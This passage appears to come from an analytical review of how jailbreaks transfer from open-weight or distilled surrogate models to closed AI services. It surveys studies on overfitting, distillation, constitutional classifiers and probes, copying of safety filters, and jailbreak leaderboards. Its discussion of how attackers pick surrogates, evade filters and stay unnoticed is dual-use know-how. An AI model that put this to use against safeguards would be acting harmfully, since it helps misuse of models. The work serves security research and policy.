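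Most of these results concern transfer between requests on the same model. Ball and colleagues ran the same analysis across models for only one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, with 9,900 cases in each direction. For strings made on Llama 3.2 and tried on Qwen, the push again predicted success, and increasing it by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 4. Strings made on Qwen worked so rarely on Llama 3.2 that no feature reached statistical significance.

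They also tested whether changing these features changes the success rate, and found small effects. Rewording a request so that it pointed less towards refusal made it slightly easier to jailbreak, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Altering the search to reward a larger push raised success on Llama 3.2 from 1.4% to 2.1%. Rewarding sideways movement raised it from 1.5% to 2.7% in a much smaller test. Each gain comes from the best of six settings, which makes the method look better than it is, and the strongest settings did worse than no reward. All these tests stayed within one model, so they do not show that an attacker could use the features to improve transfer to another model.

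The push depends on both the string and the model, and someone attacking a closed model can measure it only on a surrogate. A large push on the surrogate helps the attacker only if the same string has a similar effect on the closed model.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* that an attack's effect can fade even between two sizes of the same model. To find which parts of an input a model relies on when it judges the user's intent, they added a short phrase about intent to the end of the input, deleted pieces of the input one at a time, and recorded how much the model's prediction changed. They call the result the model's focus, which differs from the attention values that language models compute internally.

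Their main example is one harmful request, with Llama-2-7B-Chat as the source and Llama-2-13B-Chat as the target. Without an attack, the two words that carried the harmful intent received 58% of the source model's focus. After an optimised string was added, the string received 63% and the two words received 15%. On the target, the same string received only 35%, the two words received 26%, and the model refused. The share for a longer attack in ordinary language also fell, from 67% on the source to 43% on the target.

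Lin and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which in statistics means fitting one sample so closely that the result does not hold for others. The search adjusts the string over hundreds of rounds and keeps any change that works on the source model, whether it would work on every model or only exploits a quirk of the source model's weights.

They also cut the string in half and swapped the halves, which lowered its share of the source model's focus from 63% to 40%. They take this as more evidence that the string closely fits the source model. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between models, because an ordinary sentence would also lose much of its effect with its halves swapped. Sensitivity to word order therefore doesn't show that a string depends on one model's weights.

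Better evidence comes from attacks designed to fit the source model less closely. Yang and colleagues removed needless constraints from the search objective, and the average transfer rate from Llama-3-8B rose from 18.4% to 50.3%. Lin and colleagues designed an attack that adds no string. The answers it drew from Llama-2-13B-Chat averaged 3.9 on a 1-to-5 harmfulness scale, against 1.05 for the 2023 method. The 3.9 overstates pure transfer because the attack could query the target several times.

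Readable text seems to overfit less than nonsense strings, but the advantage depends on the measure. In the same tests, an attack in ordinary language avoided refusal by Llama-2-13B-Chat in 56% of cases, compared with 1.4% for the 2023 strings. But the model's answers to it averaged 1.5 for harmfulness, so most were of little use to an attacker. On Vicuna, an easier target, the nonsense strings produced more harmful answers than the readable attack.

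Lin's doctoral thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), applies this explanation to images. Image jailbreaks tend to rely on features peculiar to the source model, and slight changes to its weights can break them. Lin cites a finding that such images can fail even on another saved version of the same model. By contrast, Gupta and colleagues' soft prompts still worked after hundreds of fine-tuning steps, so it isn't clear how closely a surrogate must be related to the target.

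Evidence is mixed on whether preparing an attack on several models at once helps it transfer. It should help if overfitting is the problem, just as more data helps in statistics. Gupta and colleagues optimised attacks against one, three, five or seven image classifiers and saw no difference in transfer. *One Leak Away* (2025), which attacked a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 with the help of other fine-tuned models, reports a moderate gain from extra surrogates but little from adding a third. Cui and colleagues achieved transfer between open models with a single surrogate. An attacker may therefore gain more from a better search than from more surrogates.

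### Larger and better-defended surrogates

The tests with gpt-oss-120b and those by Cui and colleagues suggested that larger surrogates often produce attacks that transfer better. One possible reason is that models become more alike as they grow. Angell and colleagues found that similarity between two models predicted transfer more closely when both had at least 14 billion parameters. Their paper and one by Gupta and colleagues cite the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that different models converge on similar representations. If it is right, the largest open-weight models should increasingly resemble closed ones, and even representation attacks might begin to transfer between them. However, similarity can predict transfer more closely without attacks transferring more often, and the largest models Angell and colleagues studied had only 70 billion parameters.

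Safety training could produce the same pattern, because an attack that defeats a well-defended model will probably defeat a less well-defended one, whatever their sizes. In Ball and colleagues' cross-model test, attacks carried over much better from Llama 3.2 to Qwen 2.5 than in the other direction, even though Llama, the better-defended model, had only 1 billion parameters and Qwen had 3 billion. *CCJA* (2025) similarly reports that attacks prepared on Llama 2 and Llama 3 worked on Mistral and Vicuna, which have weaker safety training, almost as well as attacks prepared on those models directly, with a loss of at most 5%. So gpt-oss-120b may be a good surrogate more because it is hard to jailbreak than because it is large.

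Other evidence that size matters is thin. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* shows a jailbreak made on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that also worked on OPT-125m, which is more than 500 times smaller. But OPT-125m never had safety training, so the jailbreak had little to overcome. Lin and colleagues prepared their most transferable attack on BERT-Large, an old and very small model that isn't a chat model.

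Open-weight models should become better surrogates as they grow, especially if their developers also train them to refuse harmful requests more reliably. This training makes a model harder to misuse directly, but it also lets attackers practise against stronger defences. Attacks carry over less well from weaker defences to stronger ones, so a closed model still has some protection if its safety training is stronger than that of any open-weight model. That protection depends on the gap between the models' defences, which can differ from the gap in their abilities.

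### Which attacks would need a copy

If these accounts are right, an attacker can use a ready-made surrogate, rather than a copy of the target, to prepare attacks that exploit what models have in common, such as their understanding of ordinary language. He needs a closer match only for strings and images tuned to one model's peculiarities, which the surrogate must share. Invented conversations have transferred to closed models better than optimised strings, which fits this explanation, though the studies also differed in other ways.

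A copy made by querying the service may not share enough of the target's internal representations. Gupta and colleagues' two networks give identical outputs from different representations, so an attacker could imitate a target's answers perfectly and still have the wrong surrogate for a representation attack. Angell and colleagues found that distillation makes two models' representations more similar, but their measure ignores rotations, so it can't show that the representations line up. An attacker could be more confident that they line up if he stole the target's weights, or if the target was a lightly fine-tuned version of a model he could download. Input attacks face a smaller obstacle, because any input that works on a copy with identical answers would also work on the target. The value of an extracted surrogate therefore depends on how closely it matches the target on the strange inputs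 that attackers use, and ordinary questions and answers may reveal only part of that match.

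## How much does a copy of the target add to what anyone can download?

To measure how much copying adds, researchers need to run the same attack on the same target from two surrogates, only one of which has learned from the target's answers. Angell and colleagues did this with three pairs of models while investigating why jailbreaks transfer. Their experiment is the most direct evidence on the claim that a copy of the target adds little to what an attacker can already download (step 4 of the redundancy argument).

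### Measuring how alike two models are

Angell and colleagues applied each of 33 known jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 inputs. They sent every input ten times to each of 20 open-weight chat models, which had 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, collecting about two million answers. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. An input's strength against a model is the mean of its ten scores.

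The ten scores for an input often differed. For nearly one input in five, the same model gave at least one answer with the lowest possible score and one with the highest. A strength of 0.5 can therefore mean ten half-useful answers, or five complete ones and five refusals. The second case is much better for an attacker who can send the same input again.

Where Gupta and colleagues explain transfer by whether an attack changes a model's input or its representations, Angell and colleagues look at how similarly two models represent the same requests. They gave both models a set of harmless requests and recorded each model's representation of every request. For each request, they then listed its nearest neighbours, which are the other requests that the model represents most similarly. If *N*<sub>A</sub> and *N*<sub>B</sub> are the lists that models A and B produce for one request, the overlap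 is

|*N*<sub>A</sub> ∩ *N*<sub>B</sub>| / |*N*<sub>A</sub> ∪ *N*<sub>B</sub>|,

the number of neighbours on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Suppose each list has three neighbours and the models agree on two of them. The lists then contain four different requests between them, and the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. Combining the overlaps for all the requests gives a similarity between 0 and 1.

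In a recorded talk, Angell (2026) recalled using about 10,000 requests and 100 neighbours for each. With those numbers, a similarity of 0.28 means two models share about 44 of the 100 neighbours, and 0.42 means they share about 59. If neighbours were picked at random, two models would share about one.

A jailbreak that worked on one model was more likely to work on another if the two models were more similar. Angell called the correlation loose, but he saw no pair of models with high similarity and low transfer. The abstract of the conference version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, also reports that jailbreaks that give the model a persona to play transferred far more often than those that disguise the request with a cipher.

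A member of Angell's audience objected to measuring similarity on harmless requests. He said a model would represent such requests almost identically before and after its developer trained it to refuse harmful ones, even though its refusals would be completely different. Angell accepted that someone could construct such a case, but replied that harmless requests make the test harder to pass, so a correlation found with them is stronger evidence. That is a fair defence of the correlation, but it doesn't help an attacker choose a surrogate, because a surrogate could score high on this measure and still not refuse the same things as the target.

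### Three copies made from harmless answers

A correlation can't show that similarity causes transfer, so Angell and colleagues increased the similarity and checked whether transfer rose. In each of three pairs, they trained a smaller open-weight model (the student) on answers from a larger one (the teacher), which was also the target of the attacks. They collected these answers using only harmless requests, because a real attacker would want to avoid the provider's attention.

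They also trained the student on refusals it had written itself. Further training tends to weaken a model's refusals, and Angell said that without these examples the student's safety training broke down completely. A surrogate that refuses nothing would be useless for practising jailbreaks. The student therefore learned its ordinary answers, but not its refusals, from the target.

Similarity rose quickly and levelled off well before training ended. The largest rise was from 0.28 to 0.42, when a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model learned from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Two other pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. These gains are substantial, because few pairs among the 20 models had a similarity above 0.5. Distilling one Llama model into a smaller one barely changed their similarity, probably because the two already shared much of their training.

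The researchers measured transfer by selecting the inputs whose strength against the student was above a threshold, then calculating how often those inputs worked on the teacher. They repeated this with several thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9. One test used the 10,329 existing inputs. Another used attack strings that they optimised separately on each student before and after distillation, using Zou and colleagues' 2023 method. Transfer increased for all three pairs in both tests. Angell described the gain with existing inputs as "a little bit marginal". He said the gain with optimised strings was small for the smallest models, almost 50% for bigger ones, and larger still for the biggest.

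The test with existing inputs shows only that a copy can help an attacker choose among attacks he already has. Distillation changed the student but not the teacher or the inputs, so each input worked exactly as well on the teacher as before. The average rose only because a different set of inputs passed the threshold. The attacker would still benefit from choosing better, because he would waste fewer attempts.

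Angell's talk included an example of this sorting. A well-known role-play jailbreak had a strength of almost 0.9 against Qwen2.5-7B but worked poorly on Llama-3.1-8B. After Qwen was trained on Llama's harmless answers, it began to refuse the role-play too. An attacker testing on the distilled model would have known to drop this jailbreak, rather than waste attempts on it as they would have with the unmodified Qwen. Angell warned against generalizing from this example because he picked a jailbreak on which the models differed widely.

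Only the optimised strings could show whether a copy produces better attacks. Here too, the reported rate leaves out strings that failed on the student, which matters if distillation makes the student harder to attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker runs 100 searches on the original student, 60 produce a working string, and 20% of those transfer, giving him 12 attacks that work on the target. If only 40 searches succeed on the distilled student and 30% of those transfer, he again has 12. The transfer rate has risen by half and he has sent fewer failed attempts to the target, which may matter a lot to him, but he can't get it to comply with any more requests.

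A gain of 50% is also relative, so it could raise a transfer rate from 4% to 6% or from 40% to 60%. These increases would have very different consequences for a provider.

It is also unclear why transfer rose. The student may have become more like the teacher, as Angell and colleagues argue, or it may have become harder to jailbreak. Attacks that defeat a well-defended model tend to work on others, so attacks developed against a more resistant student would transfer better even if the student had learned nothing specific to the target. When someone at the talk asked whether the training process alone might have made the student more robust, Angell said they might not have enough evidence to tell. Training a second student on an unrelated model's answers would help separate the two explanations.

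If an attacker can improve his surrogate as much by training it on answers from any well-defended model as on the target's own answers, he can use an open-weight teacher on his own machine. Extraction resistance in the closed target would then not make his attack any harder.

Angell and colleagues list several limits. They tried only three pairs, with one pass through the training data and one choice of settings, and they tested only one kind of optimised attack, on models that handled only text. The true effect could as easily be larger as smaller than the one they measured. They ran all their experiments on a single server with eight graphics processors in under two weeks, so a well-funded attacker could train a copy for much longer and on far more answers.

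### Did anyone attack a closed model?

The paper's versions describe the models slightly differently. Anyone can download all 20 models on the accompanying list, although a note on limitations calls them "open-weight and black-box", which might suggest that some were closed. The conference version's abstract mentions only open-weight models, as did Angell in his talk. That abstract also says that distillation "systematically" increases transfer, where another version says "causally". "Systematically" fits the evidence better because so many things changed in the student at once.

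So this experiment doesn't show that a copy helps against a closed service. Angell and colleagues chose students smaller than their teachers to imitate an attack on a closed frontier model, but their largest student was half the size of its teacher, and the gap between a small open-weight model and a frontier model is probably much wider. The experiment also had no external safeguards. They kept each target's safety training fixed, so they didn't test whether stronger training would have stopped the attacks from the copy along with the others. Their results therefore don't establish their conclusion that strengthening the safeguards trained into a model cannot fix its vulnerability to attacks built by distillation, which is their reason for advising developers to rely more on external classifiers.

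A different team had attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo in this way in 2024. They trained a local "mirror" of the model on its answers to harmless requests, used the mirror to refine their jailbreaks, and then sent the jailbreaks to the target. On a subset of AdvBench, the highest success rate was 92%. A version that balanced success against the risk of detection reached 80%, with an average of 1.5 detectable jailbreak queries per request. The low number of queries is more impressive than the success rate because it left the provider very few harmful messages to notice.

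These are total success rates, however, and an unmodified surrogate would have achieved part of them. Using unmodified surrogates against GPT-3.5 Turbo, Xu and colleagues have since reached 82%, and Yang and colleagues 72.2%. The methods can't be ranked by these rates because the requests and judges differed. The results do suggest that a better search can make up for a less faithful surrogate, at least against an old target with weak defences. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the mirror attack on the leading closed models of 2025 or 2026.

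Some methods that don't require copying the target improve transfer more than distillation did in Angell's results. Yang and colleagues' improved search nearly tripled average transfer from the same downloaded model. In Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' tests, choosing a better downloaded model raised transfer to gpt-oss-120b about twelvefold. An attacker with limited time would probably try these options first, but could still add a copy later. No experiment has tested whether distillation helps as much when the search and the starting model are already good.

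### Surrogates between a stranger and a copy

Some open-weight models come from the target's developer, some are the public base from which a company built its private model, and others were trained on the target's answers. Each of these related models might give an attacker part of the benefit of a copy without the work of making one.

The most widely tested surrogate is an open-weight model unrelated to the target, so the benefit of a closer surrogate is whatever it adds to the transfer rates an unrelated one already achieves. In Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' tests, attacks from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b succeeded exactly as often at the lower threshold on Google's Gemini 3 Flash as on OpenAI's GPT-5. A shared developer might still help, because the two OpenAI models were probably trained on some of the same data and to refuse similar requests. If it did help against GPT-5, other differences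 between the targets hid the effect.

Their tests on open models are equally mixed. Attacks from gpt-oss-20b worked on gpt-oss-120b much more often than attacks from Llama-3.1-70B did, but attacks from gpt-oss-120b worked about as often on Qwen3-8B as on gpt-oss-20b. A surrogate from the target's developer may help, but an attacker can't rely on it.

A company can fine-tune an open-weight model on its own data and sell access to the result while keeping the new weights secret. An attacker can still download the original model. *One Leak Away* found that attacks prepared on the public base carried over to its fine-tuned versions better than attacks prepared on other models. This agrees with Gupta and colleagues' results for soft prompts on fine-tuned versions of one Llama model. For this kind of target, the public base already gives an attacker most of what a copy would.

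The company can change this by adapting the model to resist attacks. *TrapSuffix*, a defence against optimised attack strings, can nearly stop attacks from transferring from the base model. The two results are compatible, because ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model a new task but leaves many of its old weaknesses in place, while this defence targets those weaknesses. The defended model may still represent harmless requests much as its base does. The pair would then be a real example of the objection from Angell's audience, that two models can look alike on ordinary requests but respond differently to attacks.

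A copy of the defended model might recover some of the lost transfer, but only if it learned how the defence changes the model's responses. Answers to harmless requests may contain little information about that. When Angell and colleagues distilled between Llama models, similarity barely changed if the student was already related to the teacher, which is also discouraging for the attacker. But they measured only similarity in that experiment, and transfer could have changed without it.

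The closest possible surrogate is the target itself, which an attacker can use only by obtaining its weights. The success rate with that surrogate is a ceiling on what any copy could achieve with the same method, and the ceiling is sometimes low, as Meade and colleagues found with the larger Llama 2 model. Researchers who want to know how much copying adds should therefore report the success rates of the same attack when it is developed on an unrelated model, on a copy, and on the target. For a closed model, only the provider or someone it trusts with the weights can measure the last rate.

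### Are partial copies already public?

Developers have trained many open-weight models on the answers of closed ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have accused some developers of doing this without permission and on a large scale. Some downloadable models may therefore already be partial copies of closed targets. If training on a target's answers makes a surrogate better, an attacker could download one of these models and get the benefit of extraction without doing it themselves.

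The idea goes back to the 2023 experiment by Zou and colleagues. One of their source models, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online. Zou and colleagues suggested that this might explain why their strings worked better on OpenAI's models than on others. Some later results fit this explanation. For example, the string that Xu and colleagues prepared on Vicuna with the same method worked much better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on two Gemini models.

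But GPT-3.5 Turbo was also an easy target. Yang and colleagues got a higher success rate against it with a similar attack developed on Llama-3-8B, which had no such known link to ChatGPT. Any gain from Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers is too small to see in a comparison between these studies. The string from Vicuna failed completely on GPT-4 Turbo, which came from the same developer as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

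Angell and colleagues' results may also not apply to released models. In their experiment, learning from the target was the last stage of the student's training. A developer who distils from a closed model usually mixes that model's answers with other data, perhaps including answers from several competing models, and may train further afterwards. Each of these steps could make the developer's model less similar to any single target. The developer also wants the closed model's skill at tasks such as coding, and has no reason to copy the way it refuses requests.

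However, a commercial copying effort can collect far more answers than an academic team. Angell and colleagues also saw most of the rise in similarity early in training, so a surrogate may start to resemble the target without many answers. Only a test on real released models could settle which of these conflicting considerations matters more.

Such a test would be fairly easy with open models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has released its R1 model along with versions of Qwen and Llama models that it trained on R1's answers. Researchers could prepare attacks on one of these distilled models and on an otherwise similar model not trained on R1's answers, then try both sets of attacks on R1. They would need to check how readily each surrogate refuses, because distillation can weaken refusals, and attacks prepared on a surrogate that refuses less readily transfer less well. Without this comparison,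 the claim that the public already has useful partial copies is an inference from three laboratory pairs.

If the claim is true, it supports step 4 of the redundancy argument, because an attacker who can download a partial copy gains less by making his own. But it weakens step 5, the conclusion that preventing copies does little to protect the public. Some of the downloadable surrogate's usefulness would come from earlier copying, so a provider that prevented copying of its next model might also make future open-weight models worse surrogates for it. The provider would have to act before other developers had collected the new model's answers, since it can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

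### How the number of attempts changes the gain

Even a large improvement in transfer may matter little to an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The table uses invented success rates of 5% per attempt for attacks developed on a public model and 15% for attacks developed on a copy of the target.

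| Attempts | Public model | Copy | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15% | 10 |
| 3 | 14% | 39% | 24 |
| 10 | 40% | 80% | 40 |
| 50 | 92% | Nearly 100% | 8 |

On average, an attacker needs 20 attempts to get a first success with the public model and about seven with the copy. The copy helps most when he gets around ten attempts. With one attempt he will probably fail with either model, and with fifty he will probably succeed with either.

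Tripling the success rate is a generous assumption. An increase of half, from 5% to 7.5%, is closer to the gain Angell described for one size of model. With that increase, the copy would raise the chance of at least one success by about 7 percentage points after three attempts, 14 after ten and 6 after fifty.

Real attempts are not independent, because some requests are much harder to jailbreak than others. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' search on gpt-oss-120b succeeded on 40% of requests within 10 attempts, the same as for the public model in the invented example. Independent attempts at that rate would have reached 92% after 50 and over 99% after 100. The search reached only 74% and 90%, even though it could learn from its earlier attempts. A persistent attacker with a public surrogate may therefore still be unable to get some requests answered. A copy would be worth more than the table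 suggests if it helped with those requests, and less if it helped only with the easy ones, but we can't tell which from average transfer rates.

The provider can also penalize failed attempts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each failure carries a 10% chance that the provider closes the account. An attacker with one account who keeps trying until he succeeds or loses it would succeed 34% of the time with the public model and 64% of the time with the copy. He can no longer make up the difference by trying more times, because his account is unlikely to last for fifty attempts. If he can open new accounts freely, he can keep trying, and the copy loses most of its advantage.

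## When does an attacker still need a surrogate of the specific target?

At many closed services, a jailbreak has to get past external safeguards as well as the model's refusals. If a filter also reads the answers, the model has to comply in a form the filter doesn't recognise. These filters are separate from the model that writes the answers, so a copy trained on the target's answers lacks them, as does a downloaded chat model. An attacker using either kind of surrogate can practise against only part of the defence.

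### What a filter adds to the attacker's problem

To train its filters, called constitutional classifiers, Anthropic writes rules about what its models may and may not help with (the constitution), generates artificial examples from them, and trains classifiers on those examples to recognise help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, so about one in 20 of the attacks that beat the model's own training also got past the filter. At that rate, an attack that works 70% of the time on an unfiltered model would work less than 4% of the time on the filtered service.

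People who can adapt to a filter are a harder test of it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a trial of an early prototype in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it got detailed answers to all ten. Anthropic's later account mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws.

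The first version examined inputs and outputs separately, so attackers could get past it by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces or having the model disguise its answer. These attacks also made the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 49% and 32.3% under two of them. Guessing would score 25%, since each question has four options.

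Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a successor that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two stages. The first is a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the values Sonnet computes internally while it writes. If *ψ* is the list of these values from all layers at one point in the text, the probe's estimate that the exchange is harmful is

*σ*(*W* · *ψ* + *b*),

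where training sets the weights *W* and the constant *b*, and *σ* converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The system averages the probe's scores over neighbouring pieces of text, so one odd word doesn't trigger it. When the average is high enough, the exchange goes to a second classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the second classifier 0.45. In a trial on Sonnet 4.5's real traffic in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

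Testers tried to get this system and three earlier designs to answer eight questions about weapons. The table counts high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning single attacks that got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
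| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The newest design has the lowest rate, but testers found only one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, which is too few to rank it with confidence. At the oldest design's rate, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The two intermediate designs could easily have produced the same result.

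No tester found an attack on the newest design that answered all eight questions at that level of detail. With automated tools and a lot of effort, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the design with two classifiers in sequence. Davies, whose team tests safeguards with most of the leading developers, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the team has broken every frontier system it tried, although the work has become much harder.

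The probe poses a particular problem for anyone using a surrogate because it reads Sonnet's internal values, which the service does not reveal. An attacker could train a probe on an open-weight model and search for inputs that evade it, but those inputs would also evade Anthropic's probe only if both probes react to the same features of a text. Even a surrogate that imitates Sonnet's answers perfectly wouldn't guarantee that, because Gupta and colleagues showed that two models can give identical answers while representing them differently.

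### Weak targets fall without any surrogate

Many attackers never face this problem, because publicly known techniques work against some closed models. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested flagship models for FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, in June and July 2026. They assembled 67 techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums, which can be combined in over 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 put together by an experienced tester, using requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

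Each combination first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least 12 of 24 others. The researchers tested the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in that domain and called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of them. The table counts the combinations that were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
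|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found, estimated above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found, estimated above $14,200 |

An experienced tester's combinations, which were not tailored to either model, were universal in at least one domain 77% of the time on Grok 4.5 and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a sample that people checked, the automated judges missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failures, so the counts for these two models are probably too low.

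The average cost is total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would spend if they stopped after confirming one jailbreak in a chosen domain. Outside biology, that came to $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak on any model, and the expert combinations found none on Grok 4.5. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore overstates the result when it says that $58 bought an attack that worked "across every domain we tested". The announcement's lowest figure, $24 for a cyber jailbreak on Grok, assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

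For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, $14,200 is a statistical lower limit on the cost of this one method. After 1,000 random combinations without a success, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would work. This result is little guide to how well other methods would work. The researchers excluded adaptive attacks, which refine an input using the target's responses, because running them on every request would have cost too much. They note that these attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, has since found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

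Cisco tested attackers who could adapt during a conversation, again by querying the targets directly. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports nearly 7,000 such attacks on 15 closed models. They succeeded 88% of the time on Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off and about half as often with it on. Compared with single-message attacks, the success rate rose from about 18% to 73% on Gemini 3 Pro, from low single digits to nearly 25% on GPT-5.4, and from low single digits to between 11% and 16% on Anthropic's models.

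These rates measure individual successes, so they are compatible with FAR.AI finding no universal jailbreak on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The two Cisco tests may also differ in more than persistence, since attacks on Amazon's three Nova models succeeded less often in conversations than in single messages. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest conversation success rate of all the models, about 8%.

Rankings of this kind go out of date quickly. The security company F5, using a different measure, also ranked Grok 4.5 last in its August review, *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026). F5's later *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 third. FAR.AI's result for Grok 4.5 may therefore no longer describe the defenses an attacker would face at that service.

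FAR.AI tried its attacks directly on the target models, without preparing them on a surrogate. It used a jailbroken open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to help write the harmful requests and the grading criteria. An attacker targeting Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026 had little use for a downloaded surrogate and even less for a copy of the target. A copy could matter only against services where these attacks fail.

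### Standing in for a private filter

An attacker seems to have the most reason to copy a private filter, because no public model applies the same policy with the same thresholds. The attacker could send inputs to the service, record which ones it blocks, and train a classifier on the results. Papernot and colleagues copied a digit classifier in much the same way, by having the target label images.

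A weapons filter is harder to copy because ordinary requests reveal little about it. If it flags 0.05% of traffic, as Anthropic's did in December 2025, then 100,000 ordinary requests would produce only about 50 blocked examples. To find the boundary between what the filter blocks and what it allows, the attacker has to send requests close to that boundary, and these are the most likely to attract the provider's attention. If the service doesn't show whether the filter or the model refused a request, the attacker also can't tell which of the two he is copying.

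The attacker could instead download a published safety classifier. Meta's Llama Guard labels text as safe or unsafe, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies a written policy that its user supplies. gpt-oss-safeguard is probably a closer stand-in because the attacker can give it the provider's public rules. It may still judge a disguised request differently from the provider's classifier, whose decisions also depend on its training examples and the score at which it blocks.

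Anthropic's tests give some indirect evidence of how much two filters can differ. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and a separate classifier agreed less in their scores on jailbreak attempts than two separate classifiers did, even though all of them had learned from similar examples at the same company. A filter that another company trained on other examples would probably differ more, so Anthropic's filters may still block an input that gets past Llama Guard.

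Published filters can also be too lenient to practise on. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* reports that Llama Guard 2, reading only the prompts, caught 71.6% of the jailbreaks that one automated method wrote for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The other 28.4% would pass without any effort by the attacker to evade the filter, so the attacker would learn little about a stricter one. A direct test of published filters as surrogates would be to tune inputs until a published classifier accepts them, then count how many a private classifier also accepts.

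If a filter reads questions and answers together, an attacker with a perfect copy of the filter would also need to predict the target's answers. A downloaded chat model would write something different. An extracted surrogate that imitates the target's answers well could help, but only alongside a good copy of the filter.

An attacker can do without either copy if the service allows enough direct queries. Researchers have shown that adaptive attacks can defeat safety classifiers without a surrogate. These attacks need many queries to the live service, so the main advantage of a copy would be letting the attacker do some of that work where the provider can't see it.

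### Approximating the model's own safety decision

A model's decision to refuse can also be treated as a classifier. In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that safety training embeds such a classifier in the model. In five open models, they found that the representations of accepted and refused requests were further apart partway through the network than at its end. If the decision is largely settled by that point, an attacker might not need the later layers.

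Researchers kept only the first layers of each model, attached a small classifier, and trained it to predict whether the full model would refuse. The best of these surrogates agreed well with the full model using as little as 20% of its layers, with F1 scores above 80%. F1 penalizes both missed refusals and false alarms.

They then prepared attacks on these surrogates and tried them on the full models. Attacks prepared on the first half of Llama 2 succeeded 70% of the time against the full model, while those prepared directly on the full model succeeded 22% of the time. The surrogate may have worked better because the search had a simpler goal: changing one yes-or-no decision. Attacks developed on a surrogate can therefore succeed more often than attacks developed directly on the target, because a surrogate may permit a better method.

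An outsider could not use this against a closed model, because Noirot Ferrand and colleagues cut their surrogates out of the target, which required its weights. Someone who had stolen the weights could do the same. The researchers also labelled answers only as refusal or compliance, so some of the 70% may be useless to an attacker. An attacker also could not learn anything about a separate filter from a surrogate for the model's refusals.

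### Specialised models

A closed model for screening payments, reading medical images or processing other private data may have no public equivalent. If the company built it by fine-tuning an open-weight model, the attacker can often use that public base as the surrogate, as *One Leak Away* found. Copying the closed model is more useful if no related model is available, or if the company's training changed the base a lot.

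Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, show how cheap it can be to copy a specialised model. They sent 48,000 medical questions to Meditron-7B and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 25,000 of the answers, for about $12. They used only Meditron's answers, as if it were a closed service, but an attacker would have no reason to copy Meditron because anyone can download its weights.

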